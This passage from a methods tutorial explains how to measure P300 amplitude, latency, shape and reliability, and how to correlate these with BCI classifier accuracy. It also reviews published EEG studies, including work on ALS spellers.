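**Fractional-area latency** is the time at which the area under the waveform reaches a set fraction of its total, usually 50%. It uses the whole wave, so one noisy point affects it less than it affects peak latency. Averaged across the seven components in ERP CORE, measurement error was about 2.7 times as large for peak latency as for 50% area latency. But area latency depends more on the measurement window. If the window cuts off the end of a late P300, the 50% point moves earlier.

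**Distance from the group's latency** is the absolute difference between a person's latency and that of the group whose data trained the classifier. When the classifier trains on everyone but one person, the reference latency should also exclude that person. Noise increases this distance because an absolute value can't be negative. Someone whose true latency matches the group's would show an average distance of 14 ms if their latency had a random error of 17 ms, and 32 ms if the error were 40 ms.

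#### Jitter and the shrinking average

**Latency jitter** is the standard deviation of a person's P300 latency across epochs. It affects amplitude too, because averaging waves that peak at different times smears them out. Suppose every epoch contains a Gaussian P300 with height a and standard deviation s, and its timing shifts from epoch to epoch by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation j. The average is then another Gaussian curve, with

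height = a · s/√(s² + j²) and standard deviation = √(s² + j²)

The area stays the same, so the curve gets lower as it gets wider. If s and j are both 60 ms, a 10 µV P300 has a peak of 7.1 µV in the average, and the averaged curve has a standard deviation of 85 ms. The peak would be 8.9 µV with 30 ms of jitter and 4.5 µV with 120 ms.

A low averaged amplitude can therefore result from variable timing. The averaged waveform alone can't show whether it does, because a person whose P300 had constant timing, a 7.1 µV peak and a standard deviation of 85 ms in every epoch would produce exactly the same curve. Mean amplitude is less sensitive to jitter than peak amplitude. If the P300 is in the middle of a 300 ms window, 60 ms of jitter reduces the mean by 7%, from 5.0 to 4.6 µV, and the peak by 29%.

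Researchers usually estimate jitter by shifting single epochs in time to find the best match, as Mowla and colleagues did, but noise inflates the estimate. They can check how much by adding an artificial P300 with fixed timing to target-free stretches of the same person's recording and running the same procedure, since any jitter it finds there comes from noise.

### Shape

**Correlation with a template** compares the person's averaged waveform with a typical one, usually the average of other people, point by point across the window. Without noise, the correlation ignores overall size, so a P300 half as large as the template but otherwise identical scores 1. With noise, the correlation depends partly on the ratio of amplitude to noise as well as on shape. For example, averaging 40 epochs with 10 µV of noise each leaves 1.6 µV of noise. Suppose two people's P300s match the template's shape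 exactly, both with a standard deviation of 60 ms and centred in a 300 ms window. If the noise is unrelated from one time point to the next, the person with a 10 µV peak would correlate with a clean template at about 0.90, and the person with a 5 µV peak at about 0.72.

The template must exclude the person being scored, because otherwise that person's noise is in both the recording and the template. If ten people's recordings contain only unrelated noise of equal size, each still correlates at 0.32 with the average of all ten. If one person's voltages are three times as large as everyone else's, that person's recording correlates at 0.71 with the average and the others at 0.24. People with larger voltages would then appear to have a more typical response shape, even though the recordings share no response. For a classifier trained on other people, the natural template is the average of its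 training group, which already excludes the person tested.

**Width** is usually the time between the two points where the wave crosses half its peak height. For a Gaussian curve, it is about 2.4 times the standard deviation, or 141 ms for the 60 ms example. Jitter of 60 ms would increase the width to 200 ms. An overlapping P3a can also increase it, and noise near the half-height points makes it unstable.

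**Similarity of scalp distribution** compares a person's pattern of voltages across electrodes, at one moment or averaged over the window, with the group's pattern. A correlation across electrodes is unaffected by the overall strength of the response. It is also unaffected by the choice of reference, because changing the reference adds the same voltage to every electrode. An equivalent method subtracts the average across electrodes and divides by the global field power, which *Event-Related Potential Correlates of Valence, Arousal, and Subjective Significance* defines as the standard deviation across electrodes at a given time. As with waveforms, the group's pattern must exclude the person being scored, and noise lowers the similarity most in people with a weak P300. A crooked cap or leftover eye movements can also lower it.

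### How precisely each person was measured

Researchers should report how much of the variation in a measure is error, since error generally weakens its correlation with accuracy. The traditional method is split-half reliability, in which researchers average each person's odd and even epochs separately, measure the P300 in both averages and correlate the scores across people. Each score uses only half the data, so they correct the correlation r with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r). A correlation of 0.70 between halves gives a reliability of 0.82 for the full recording.

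Split-half reliability gives a single number for the whole group. The standardized measurement error (SME) that Luck and colleagues proposed gives one for each person. It estimates how much a person's score would vary, as a standard deviation, if the researchers could repeat the recording many times without the person learning or tiring. For mean amplitude,

SME = SD/√n

where SD is the standard deviation of the mean amplitudes in single epochs and n is the number of epochs. In the person described above, the rare stimuli had an SD of 5.73 µV over 20 epochs, which gives an SME of 1.28 µV. The frequent stimuli had a similar SD of 4.96 µV, but with 80 epochs the SME was only 0.56 µV.

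This formula doesn't work for peak amplitude or for the latency measures, because measuring the averaged waveform gives a different result from averaging the single-epoch measurements. Luck and colleagues use bootstrapping instead. They draw n epochs at random from a person's n epochs, allowing repeats, then average them and measure the P300. They repeat this thousands of times, and the standard deviation of the resulting scores is the SME. They advise having at least eight epochs, and found reasonably stable results with 20. The EEG programs ERPLAB, BrainVision Analyzer and MNE-Python now offer the measure, according to ERP Info.

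Individual SMEs also give a reliability for the group:

reliability = 1 − (average squared SME)/(variance of scores across people)

In the letter task, mean amplitude after targets had a standard deviation of about 5.0 µV across people. If everyone had an SME of 1.28 µV, reliability would be about 0.93. Latency is usually harder to measure than amplitude. In people over 80, *Cardiorespiratory fitness is associated with cognitive performance in 80 + -year-olds* found reliabilities of 0.88 to 0.92 for P300 amplitude and 0.77 to 0.83 for latency. Measurement error may therefore weaken the correlation between latency and accuracy more than the correlation between amplitude and accuracy.

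Some people's P300s can be badly measured even when the group figure is good. Zhang and Luck found that the SME was three to five times as large in some people as in others, mainly because their single epochs varied more. If nine people have an SME of 1 µV and the tenth has 5 µV, that one person accounts for almost three quarters of the group's error variance. Researchers who want to exclude such people need to set the rule in advance. Noisy recordings also tend to be hard to classify, so exclusion removes people from the low end of the accuracy range.

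The SME measures only precision. A biased measure can have a low SME, and Luck and colleagues note that connecting every electrode to the reference would give a near-perfect SME and meaningless data. Jitter and real changes in a person's P300 from trial to trial also count as error. The SME shrinks as the number of epochs grows, so it is not the noise level that the formula for d′ requires. For a classifier that labels single epochs, that noise level is the SD.

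| Measure | What it captures | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Peak amplitude | Height of the averaged P300 | Noise, few epochs, jitter, baseline |
| Mean amplitude | Average voltage in the window | Late or early P300, overlapping components, baseline |
| Positive area | Size and duration of the positive wave | Window limits, baseline, noise when the response is weak |
| Peak-to-peak amplitude | Distance from trough to peak | N200 or a later trough, noise at both ends, jitter |
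| RMS amplitude | Overall size of the voltage | Any component, noise, baseline |
| Peak latency | Time of the highest point | Noise, flat waveforms, window edges |
| 50% area latency | Midpoint of the wave's area | Window limits, overlapping components |
| Distance from group latency | Mismatch in timing with the training group | Latency error, which increases it |
| Latency jitter | Variation in timing across epochs | Noise, weak P300 |
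| Correlation with a template | Similarity of waveform | Amplitude relative to noise, latency, including the person in the template |
| Width | Duration of the averaged P300 | Jitter, P3a overlap, noise |
| Scalp similarity | Similarity of the pattern across electrodes | Cap position, eye artifacts, noise |

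## Score the classifier and compute the correlation

The other variable in the correlation is a score for how well the classifier labels each person's epochs. Like the P300 measures, this score contains error.

### Which score to use

Plain accuracy, the percentage of correct labels, is a poor measure for an oddball task because most epochs are non-targets. *How to evaluate an agent's behavior to infrequent events?* (Straube and Krell, 2014) gives an example with one target for every four non-targets, the same ratio as in the letter task. A classifier that recognises 90% of targets and 70% of non-targets has a plain accuracy of 74%, while one that labels everything "non-target" gets 80%. Balanced accuracy correctly ranks the first classifier higher, at 80% to 50%.

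*Class imbalance should not throw you off balance* (Thölke, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2023) varies the class ratio in simulated data and brain recordings, and recommends balanced accuracy for routine use. The AUC doesn't depend on the class ratio either, and *The largest EEG-based BCI reproducibility study for open science* (2024) uses it for P300 data. The AUC is the better score for a classifier trained on other people, because a badly placed threshold doesn't lower it. Either score works for a classifier trained on the same person.

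Studies of spelling systems often report letter accuracy instead, the percentage of letters spelled correctly. A typical speller flashes the rows and columns of a six-by-six grid many times, adds up the classifier's scores for each row and column, and picks the letter where the highest-scoring row and column cross. This pooling exaggerates some differences between people and hides others. The table shows the Gaussian model's predictions for a classifier that uses one voltage with 10 µV of noise, if each row and column flashes 16 times and the noise is unrelated between flashes.

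| Target minus non-target | Balanced accuracy, single epochs | Letter accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 µV | 50% | 3% |
| 2.5 µV | 55% | 20% |
| 5 µV | 60% | 58% |
| 7.5 µV | 65% | 87% |
| 10 µV | 69% | 98% |
| 20 µV | 84% | 100% |

Letter accuracy hardly distinguishes a 10 µV difference from a 20 µV one, and real scores cluster at the extremes in the same way. In *EEG correlates of P300-based brain–computer interface (BCI) performance* (Mak, McFarland and colleagues, 2012), people with ALS spelled every letter correctly in almost half of the runs and none in 30% of them. *Brain-computer interface (BCI) evaluation in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (McCane, Sellers and colleagues, 2014) tested 25 people, of whom 17 scored between 71% and 100% and eight scored between 0% and 36%. All eight low scorers had visual impairments that apparently kept them from seeing the flashes well, so pooling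 does not fully explain the gap. A correlation computed on such scores mostly reflects the difference between the two groups and gives little evidence of whether accuracy rises with amplitude within either one.

Letter accuracy is also coarse. McCane and colleagues scored 14 letters per person, so each letter was worth 7 percentage points. Researchers who have the recordings can avoid both problems by scoring the same classifier on single epochs.

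### Score and measure on different epochs

A classifier can memorise its training epochs, so its accuracy is meaningful only on new epochs. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the epochs into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until they have tested on each part once. Thölke and colleagues advise keeping the share of targets equal across the parts. Keeping each block of trials within a single part is also safer, because neighbouring epochs share slow drifts and sometimes overlapping responses.

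Another problem arises when the P300 measure and the accuracy come from the same epochs, and cross-validation doesn't prevent it. Suppose everyone has the same true P300, and the classifier uses a single voltage with a d′ of 1. In some people's test epochs, noise happens to push the target voltages upwards, which raises the measured amplitude and lifts more targets over the classifier's threshold. Across people, amplitude and balanced accuracy would then correlate at 0.76. Recording more epochs shrinks the error in both measures but leaves the correlation between the errors at 0.76. In real data, true differences between people dilute the effect.

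A classifier that ignores the P300 can produce the same artifact, because EEG noise is correlated over time. If the classifier used only an earlier positive response, and the noise there correlated at 0.5 with the noise in the P300 window, P300 amplitude and accuracy would still correlate at 0.38. If it used a negative response such as the N200 instead, the correlation would be −0.38.

The remedy is to measure the P300 in one set of epochs and score the classifier in another. If the classifier was trained on other people, researchers can measure the P300 in the odd-numbered blocks and accuracy in the even-numbered ones, then swap the halves and average the two correlations. If it was trained on the same person, they need a third set of epochs for training. Using fewer epochs adds error to each measure, but the errors in the two measures are unrelated, and researchers can estimate them. Mak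 and colleagues took both measures from the same runs. McCane and colleagues averaged each person's responses over nine runs and took accuracy from the last four, so their two measures share some data.

### Error in the accuracies

If a classifier labels n epochs, half of them targets, and has a true accuracy of p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 epochs and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. For unequal classes, the standard error of balanced accuracy is half of √(p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of targets and non-targets and the true accuracy p is assumed to be the same for both. For the letter task, which has about 40 targets among 200 epochs, this gives 4.1 points. Most of the error comes from the small number of targets, so the 200 epochs give the same precision as about 128 balanced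 ones.

An error of 4.6 points matters more when people's true accuracies differ less. If those accuracies have a standard deviation of 6 points, the reliability of the scores is 6²/(6² + 4.6²), or about 0.63, so more than a third of the variation in measured accuracy is error.

This formula describes the best case. For 100 independent samples, the formula puts 90% of measured accuracies within about 7 points of the true value, according to Varoquaux (2017) in *Cross-validation failure*. In real brain-imaging data, and in simulations that included training the classifier, the range was closer to 10 points. That corresponds to a standard error of about 6.1 points and would lower the reliability in the example to 0.49. The spread of accuracy across the cross-validation folds is an unreliable substitute for the formula because the folds share training data. In Varoquaux's simulations, error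 bars based on this spread were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. Repeating the cross-validation with new splits doesn't help much because it adds no new epochs.

Researchers can estimate the reliability directly by applying the split-half method to the accuracies on odd and even test epochs. A strong group result doesn't necessarily mean the scores are reliable. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, describe how measures that show robust effects within a group tend to have low test-retest reliability. An effect is easy to detect when everyone shows it to about the same degree, but then the scores vary too little between people to correlate well with other measures. *Using Multivariate Pattern Analysis to Increase Effect Sizes for ERP Amplitude Comparisons* reports that classifiers gave larger effects than mean amplitude in 7 of 10 comparisons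 on the ERP CORE data. It calculated effect size as the group average divided by the standard deviation of the difference, so a larger value could partly mean that people differed less.

#### How error weakens the correlation

*A standard for test reliability in group research* gives Spearman's attenuation formula:

r_observed = r_true · √(rel_x · rel_y)

Here rel_x and rel_y are the reliabilities of the two measures. If P300 amplitude and accuracy truly correlate at 0.6 and have reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.63, the expected observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.93 × 0.63), or about 0.46. If latency also truly correlated with accuracy at 0.6 but had a reliability of only 0.80, the expected observed correlation would be about 0.43.

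Dividing by the square root reverses the calculation, turning an observed 0.42 into an estimated true correlation of 0.55. The correction can be large. *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* corrected for reliabilities between 0.46 and 0.66, which raised the correlations between the two costs in psychological tasks from about 0.3 to about 0.5. The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. When amplitude and accuracy come from the same epochs, their errors may be related, so the observed correlation may already be too high and the correction would inflate it further.

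### Which correlation to compute

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and one person with extreme values can dominate it. Spearman's correlation uses ranks, so it captures any relation that consistently rises or falls and limits the influence of extreme values. The percentage-bend correlation, which Ehinger and Bonasch used, reduces the weight of extreme values on each measure separately. A skipped correlation finds the centre of the cloud of points, drops people who lie far from it in any direction, and corrects the significance test for their removal.

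Pernet, Wilcox and Rousselet (2013), in *Robust Correlation Analyses*, compared these methods in simulations. When two unrelated variables contained 10% outliers that were high on both, Pearson's correlation averaged 0.77. Spearman's and the percentage-bend correlation averaged about 0.27, and the skipped version of Pearson's averaged 0.02. Pearson's was the best choice for normal data. Its chance of detecting a real relation was up to 6 percentage points higher than the percentage-bend correlation's, 10 points higher than Spearman's and 23 points higher than the skipped correlation's.

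Schwarzkopf, De Haas and Rees (2012), in *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis*, objected that skipped correlations miss true relations and often give false positives. Pernet and colleagues traced the false positives to the rule for spotting outliers. In samples of ten with one outlier, one common rule gave false positives 14% of the time, and the rule Pernet and colleagues recommend gave them 5% of the time. Deleting outliers and then computing Pearson's correlation in the ordinary way gave them 39% of the time.

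Schwarzkopf and colleagues also objected that a purely statistical rule ignores what outliers mean biologically, which applies to the P300 too. A person with a 25 µV P300 and 95% accuracy may be the most informative in the sample, unlike a person with a loose electrode. Researchers should inspect the recordings of people with extreme values and report the correlation with and without them. *P300 Speller Performance Predictor Based on RSVP Multi-feature* reported correlations of 0.38 with outliers and 0.42 without, so the outliers made little difference. Pernet and colleagues add that researchers should choose a method based on the data, not the results.

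#### When a straight line is wrong

Single-epoch accuracy levels off at high d′, but only slightly over the usual range. For the six people in the table above, Pearson's correlation between amplitude and balanced accuracy is above 0.99. It is only 0.84 between amplitude and letter accuracy, although both scores are exact functions of amplitude. Spearman's correlation is 1 in both cases. Balanced accuracy can also be converted back to d′, using d′ = 2Φ⁻¹(balanced accuracy), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The conversion straightens the curve, but it magnifies errors near 100% and fails at 100%. For letter accuracy, a logistic regression on the number of correct and incorrect letters can handle scores of 0% and 100%.

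Spearman's correlation doesn't help if accuracy rises and then falls as the signal measure increases, as it should with latency. Researchers then need to use the distance from the group's latency instead of latency itself, or fit a model with a squared term. A scatter plot usually reveals the problem. Pernet and colleagues illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that all have a Pearson correlation of 0.81. In one, the points lie on a curve that rises and falls, and in another, a single point creates the whole correlation.

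### How precise the correlation is

The usual confidence interval for Pearson's correlation relies on Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

For roughly normal data, the Fisher-transformed correlation, z, has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of people. To get a 95% confidence interval, researchers add and subtract 1.96 standard errors from z and convert both ends back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1). A correlation of 0.42 gives a z of 0.448. With 40 people, the standard error is 0.164, so the interval for z runs from 0.125 to 0.770 and the interval for r from 0.12 to 0.65. The interval for r would run from −0.03 to 0.73 with 20 people, and from 0.24 to 0.57 with 100. Researchers would need around 260 people to narrow it to about 0.1 on either side.

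The number of epochs per person doesn't appear in this formula. More epochs raise the reliability, which brings the observed correlation closer to the true one, but only more people make the interval much narrower. The attenuation correction widens the interval. With the reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.63 from above, the interval for 40 people becomes 0.16 to 0.85, even if both reliabilities are known exactly.

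If the expected correlation is 0.42, a study needs about 42 people for an 80% chance of a significant result. For 0.30, it needs about 85. Significant results from smaller studies also tend to overestimate the correlation. With 20 people, the observed correlation must reach 0.44 to be significant, so if the true value is 0.42, every significant positive result will be too high. A non-significant result from 20 people is uninformative too, because the confidence interval usually includes both zero and quite strong correlations.

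For Spearman's or a robust correlation, researchers can use a bootstrap interval. They draw n people at random with replacement, recompute the correlation, repeat this thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the values as the interval. They must draw people, not epochs. Pernet and colleagues warn that bootstrapping doesn't protect Pearson's correlation from outliers.

### Testing many measures

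Mak and colleagues computed 21 features at eight electrodes, 168 in all. If none of them were related to accuracy, about eight would still pass the 5% threshold on average.

The analyst also has to choose a classifier and its settings. Varoquaux took brain scans of one person and swapped the labels in half of the sessions, so that no classifier should beat chance. He then ran almost 50 standard combinations of classifier and settings. With all 12 sessions, the accuracies stayed between 44% and 52%, but with four sessions, one combination reached 71%. Trying several classifiers and reporting the one whose accuracies correlate best with the P300 exploits the same kind of variation.

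The simplest remedy is to choose one primary measure and one classifier in advance, and to label everything else exploratory.

A permutation test can correct for testing many measures at once. Researchers shuffle the accuracies among the people, recompute all the correlations and record the largest in absolute size. They repeat this several thousand times and find the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. Any correlation in the unshuffled data with a larger absolute size is significant at the corrected 5% level. Shuffling the accuracies leaves the relations between the measures intact, so the test accounts for their overlap. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, ignores that overlap. For 168 features and 20 people, it would require a correlation of about 0.73.

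The most convincing remedy is to choose the measure in one sample and test it in a second sample of different people. Mak and colleagues selected features using three runs and checked them on a fourth, which shows that the pattern held over time. But all four runs came from the same 20 people, so a chance pattern across those people would also have passed the check.

### Several runs from each person

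Researchers sometimes treat every run as a separate point, so that four runs from each of 20 people become 80 points. This exaggerates the evidence, because a person with a large P300 in one run usually has one in the next. Suppose amplitude correlates at 0.9 between runs of the same person, and so does accuracy. If amplitude and accuracy are unrelated, the sampling variance of their correlation is larger than for 80 independent points by a factor of about

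1 + (4 − 1) × 0.9 × 0.9 = 3.4

The 80 points then carry about as much information as 23 independent ones. A test that treats all 80 as independent gives a false positive about 29% of the time instead of 5%. A correlation of 0.3 has a p-value of 0.007 with 80 independent points but is not significant with 23. This weakness affects the strong relation that Mowla and colleagues found between jitter and accuracy.

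To compare people, the simplest solution is to average each person's runs, which leaves 20 points and makes each one more reliable. A mixed-effects model can use all the runs while accounting for the similarity between runs from the same person. Mak and colleagues also used within-subject centring, which subtracts each person's average from that person's runs. This tests whether a person's accuracy is higher in runs where their P300 is larger, not whether people with a larger P300 have higher accuracy.

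### Comparing amplitude with latency

*P300 Speller Performance Predictor Based on RSVP Multi-feature* reports that speller performance correlated significantly with P300 amplitude (0.42) but not with latency (−0.22). A significant correlation and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other, so these results alone do not show that amplitude matters more. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) note in *cocor* that neuroscientists often mistakenly infer a difference from such results.

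A valid comparison tests the difference directly. Both correlations come from the same people and involve the same accuracies, so the test also needs the correlation between amplitude and latency. García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, compared ten such tests in simulations and preferred Williams' test:

t = (r₁ − r₂) · √[ (n − 3)(1 + r₁₂) / (2R + r̄²(1 − r₁₂)³(n − 3)/(n − 1)) ]

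R = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two measures with accuracy, r̄ is their average, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the measures. The result follows a t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom.

The correlations have opposite signs, so researchers must reverse the sign of latency before comparing their strength. Higher values then mean earlier responses. Suppose that in a study of 40 people, accuracy correlated at 0.42 with amplitude and −0.22 with latency, and that amplitude and latency correlated at −0.41, as they did in the data of McCane and colleagues. After the reversal, r₁ is 0.42, r₂ is 0.22 and r₁₂ is 0.41. Williams' test gives t = 1.23 and p = 0.23, so there is no good evidence that amplitude is the better predictor, even though only amplitude is significant on its own. A study would need roughly 200 people for an 80% chance of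 detecting a difference of this size.

Without the reversal, the test gives p = 0.02, but that p-value is for a different question, whether 0.42 differs from −0.22. García‐Pérez advises deciding which question to ask before seeing the data.

The same test can compare two components. In McCane and colleagues' data, accuracy correlated at 0.55 with the P300 and at −0.70 with a later negative peak, and the two peaks correlated at −0.73. With the sign of the negative peak reversed, Williams' test gives t = −1.34 and p = 0.20 for 25 people, so the data don't show which peak is more closely related to accuracy. The p-value is approximate because the test assumes normally distributed data and these accuracies fell into two clusters.

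Diedenhofen and Musch's free program, cocor, runs these tests from the three correlations and the number of people. By default it prints the results of every test, including some that García‐Pérez advises against, so researchers should choose one in advance. It also uses Zou's method to calculate a confidence interval for the difference. In the example with 40 people, the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.52, so amplitude could be a much stronger predictor than latency or a slightly weaker one.

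Even a significant difference may only reflect the lower reliability of latency, so researchers should report the reliability of both measures alongside the comparison.

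## Compare what published correlations have found

Published correlations between accuracy and the amplitude of the P300 or a similar component range from about zero to 0.84. Much of this spread comes from differences in how closely the amplitude measure matches the classifier's input. The strongest correlation comes from a study that measured amplitude and accuracy at the same moment in the same epochs, and the weakest comes from one that measured the P300 in a different task.

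### Seven components in the same 40 people

Ehinger and Bonasch found correlations of 0.29 to 0.58 between amplitude and accuracy, which were significant for all seven components before any correction for multiple tests. Their results held whether they trained the network on data from the same person or from other people.

A general difference between people could explain all seven correlations. Someone with a thin skull or good electrode contact might have large responses and high accuracy in every task, whatever the network used. Ehinger and Bonasch could check this because the same people did all the tasks. If the explanation were right, people with a large P300 should also have large responses in the other tasks, and people who were easy to classify in one task should be easy to classify in the rest.

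Correlations between components averaged close to zero across the 21 pairs, at 0.03 for amplitude and 0.08 for accuracy. Only one of the 42 correlations was significant, and chance alone would produce about two. The significant correlation, 0.42, was between the amplitudes of the N170, a response to faces, and the lateralized readiness potential, which precedes a hand movement.

Under a simple model, a general trait could explain little of the correlation between amplitude and accuracy. Suppose that in every task the trait correlates at g with amplitude and at h with accuracy, and that nothing else links the two. Then amplitude and accuracy correlate at gh within a task, while amplitudes correlate at g² between tasks and accuracies at h². If g² is 0.03 and h² is 0.08, the within-task correlation is √(0.03 × 0.08), or about 0.05, compared with an observed average of 0.42.

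The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the averages. With 40 people, the confidence interval for a single correlation near zero extends about 0.31 either side. Measurement error could also hide a real relation. Ehinger and Bonasch argue that this error should matter least in the three tasks with the highest accuracy, and those tasks did not correlate with each other either. They still advise caution about a null result.

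They also report that 38 of the 40 people had above-average accuracy in at least two tasks, and suggest that someone who can't operate a brain-computer interface with one task might succeed with another. If everyone had an independent 50% chance of being above average in each task, the expected number would be 37.5. By this count, accuracy in one task was almost unrelated to accuracy in another, although Ehinger and Bonasch note that a few people did better overall.

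The result rules out skull thickness, or any other trait that affects all tasks equally, as the only cause of the differences between people. Such traits could still explain part of the differences. Skull thickness also varies across the head, so it could weaken one component more than another. Ehinger and Bonasch favour a different explanation, that people differ in the orientation of the cortex that generates each component. If that cortex faces an unusual direction, less of its voltage reaches the usual electrodes. People with low accuracy should then have unusual scalp distributions, but Ehinger and Bonasch did not test this.

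For the P300, this means the correlation probably comes from something specific to the letter task. That could be the P300 itself or another signal that varies with it in that task, such as activity related to the button press.

### A speller for people with ALS

Mak and colleagues recorded 20 people with ALS in their homes as they used a P300 speller. For each person, they trained an SWLDA classifier on 21 letters and then measured letter accuracy in four further runs, which gave 80 runs in all. Three kinds of measure predicted accuracy:

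- The RMS amplitude of the response to targets over the 800 ms after the flash correlated at 0.48 at Cz, the electrode at the top of the head.
- The negative peak of the same response correlated at −0.44 at Cz, so people with a deeper trough spelled more accurately.
- Theta power, the strength of the rhythms between 4.5 and 8 Hz in the continuous recording, correlated at −0.45 at PO7, an electrode towards the back of the head on the left.

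The two ERP measures correlated significantly with accuracy at the five frontal, central and parietal electrodes but not at the three electrodes furthest back. Theta power correlated with accuracy at all eight electrodes, with coefficients between −0.39 and −0.45.

The flashes, which appeared four times a second, are an unlikely source of the theta power. When Mak and colleagues compared the runs with the highest and lowest accuracy, the low-accuracy runs had more power at every frequency from 4 to 8 Hz, and less of it at 4 Hz than at the higher frequencies. They suggest that people with more theta power may have been less alert.

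Theta power in the continuous recording correlated with accuracy almost as strongly as the best ERP measure did, even though theta power doesn't indicate which flashes contained the target letter. A correlation of this size therefore can't show that a classifier uses the measured signal to separate targets from non-targets.

The model that Mak and colleagues selected did not include the height of the positive peak, the measure closest to the usual definition of P300 amplitude. They built four models by stepwise regression, which adds a measure only if it improves the prediction. The selected model used RMS amplitude at three electrodes, the negative peak at Pz and theta power at PO7. It explained 55% of the variance in the run left out of its training, compared with 36 to 41% for the other three. One of the other models included the positive peak at Pz, but with a negative weight.

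This doesn't show that the P300 was irrelevant. RMS amplitude includes the positive peak, so the peak may have added little once RMS was in the model. The weights are also hard to interpret individually. RMS amplitude at Fz and P3 correlated positively with accuracy on its own but received negative weights in the model. Mak and colleagues think the model used those electrodes to cancel noise in the RMS measure at Cz.

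The p-values assume that the 80 runs are independent. If the runs from each person are as similar as in the example in the previous section, the 80 runs carry about as much information as 23 independent points. A correlation would then have to exceed 0.41 to be significant. Of the 24 correlations that Mak and colleagues list for the three measures, only the three in the list above exceed that threshold, even before any correction for testing 168 features.

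Mak and colleagues also tested whether a person spelled more accurately in runs where these measures were more favourable, but found no significant within-subject correlation for any of the three. However, there was little variation to explain, because each person contributed only four runs and almost 80% of all runs scored either 0% or 100%. The researchers say that having one session per person limited their ability to detect such effects.

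McCane and colleagues found that a late negative peak predicted accuracy. Their study shares several authors and most of its procedure with that of Mak and colleagues, so the two groups of participants may overlap. It would therefore be unsafe to count the finding as independent confirmation that troughs matter.

### The P300 measured in a different task

In *Prediction of Auditory and Visual P300 Brain-Computer Interface Aptitude* (2013), Halder, Hammer and colleagues wanted a five-minute test that could predict how well someone would use a speller. Forty healthy people first counted 60 rare tones among 240 frequent ones. They then used a visual speller with flashing letters and an auditory speller with spoken numbers. An SWLDA classifier trained on each person's data chose the letters.

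In the visual speller, 28 of the 40 people spelled every letter correctly, which left little variation to predict. The researchers therefore recalculated performance as the number of rounds of flashes each person needed to reach 70% accuracy. Because a lower number is better, the table reverses the sign of each correlation, so a positive value means people with a larger response performed better.

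| Response to the rare tones | Auditory speller | Visual speller |
|---|---|---|
| N200 depth at Cz | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| P300 height at Cz | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Late positive peak at POz | 0.26 | 0.46 |

The P300 did not predict performance in either speller. Across all 63 electrodes and all time points, the strongest correlations with performance fell at about 220 ms and between 400 and 600 ms, outside the 250 to 400 ms window in which the P300 occurred. Halder and colleagues conclude that P300 spellers depend on a variety of components, not only the P300.

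The conclusion may well be true, but this correlation is weak evidence for it. The researchers measured the P300 to tones, while the visual classifier received responses to flashing letters. Suppose the two P300s correlate at 0.5 across people, and the P300 to letters correlates with performance at 0.42. If nothing else links the P300 to tones with performance, they should correlate at only 0.21. With 40 people, a true correlation of 0.21 has only about a 25% chance of being statistically significant. The confidence interval for the visual speller's correlation runs from −0.27 to 0.36, which includes 0.21.

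Results from the spellers themselves also suggest that the P300 mattered. Halder and colleagues divided people into better and worse performers, and the better ones had a significantly larger P300 in both spellers. The researchers also trained separate classifiers on successive 50 ms windows. In the visual speller, letter accuracy peaked at 95% around 300 ms for the better performers and at 68% around 350 ms for the worse performers. The P300 window therefore contained a lot of class information, although other responses may overlap with the P300 at those times.

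The stronger results for the N200 and the late peak should also be treated with caution, because Halder and colleagues chose these peaks after seeing the map of correlations and then tested them in the same people, which exaggerates their strength. Even without that problem, it is uncertain whether the N200 predicted visual speller performance better than the P300 did. Williams' test of the difference gives p = 0.05 if the two peaks are unrelated and p = 0.02 if they correlate at 0.3.

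One of the six latency correlations was significant. People with a later P300 to tones did better with the auditory speller (r = 0.32 after the sign change), but not with the visual one. With twelve amplitude and latency correlations in total, this result could easily be due to chance.

### Amplitude and accuracy from the same moment

The strongest amplitude correlation comes from *Decoding Analyses Show Dynamic Waxing and Waning of Event-Related Potentials* (Herrera-Diaz, Boshra and colleagues, 2025). The study is about coma, but the correlation excludes its three coma patients and uses only its 17 healthy volunteers, aged 19 to 56.

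The volunteers heard a series of tones, some of which differed in duration. An unusual tone evokes the mismatch negativity, a negative component that peaks roughly 100 to 250 ms later, and then a P3a. The researchers trained a separate SVM for each time point on the voltages at 11 electrodes, averaged over five epochs. They compared each component's average voltage around its peak with the highest AUC in the same part of the epoch. Across people, the AUC correlated at 0.84 with P3a amplitude and at −0.67 with mismatch negativity amplitude. The negative sign means that the AUC tended to be higher for people with a deeper mismatch negativity.

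With 17 people, the confidence intervals run from 0.61 to 0.94 for the P3a and, ignoring the sign, from 0.28 to 0.87 for the mismatch negativity. The lower limit for the P3a is above the average that Ehinger and Bonasch found. The study's design helps to explain the difference. A classifier that receives only the voltages at 300 ms can't use the mismatch negativity at 180 ms or a movement at 500 ms. Such a classifier is close to the single-voltage classifier in the Gaussian model, whose accuracy depends directly on amplitude and noise. The researchers also combined up to five blocks of tones recorded over 12 hours, which reduced measurement error. They took amplitude and AUC from the same epochs, which can inflate the correlation.

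The result is good evidence that people with a larger P3a have more class information in their signals at the time of the P3a. It is weak evidence about a classifier that receives the whole epoch, because that classifier can rely on other moments. Only seven of the 17 people had their highest AUC during the P3a, and the other ten apparently had theirs during the mismatch negativity. A correlation with one component can therefore be strong even when another component is more useful for classifying most of the people.

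### Signal relative to noise

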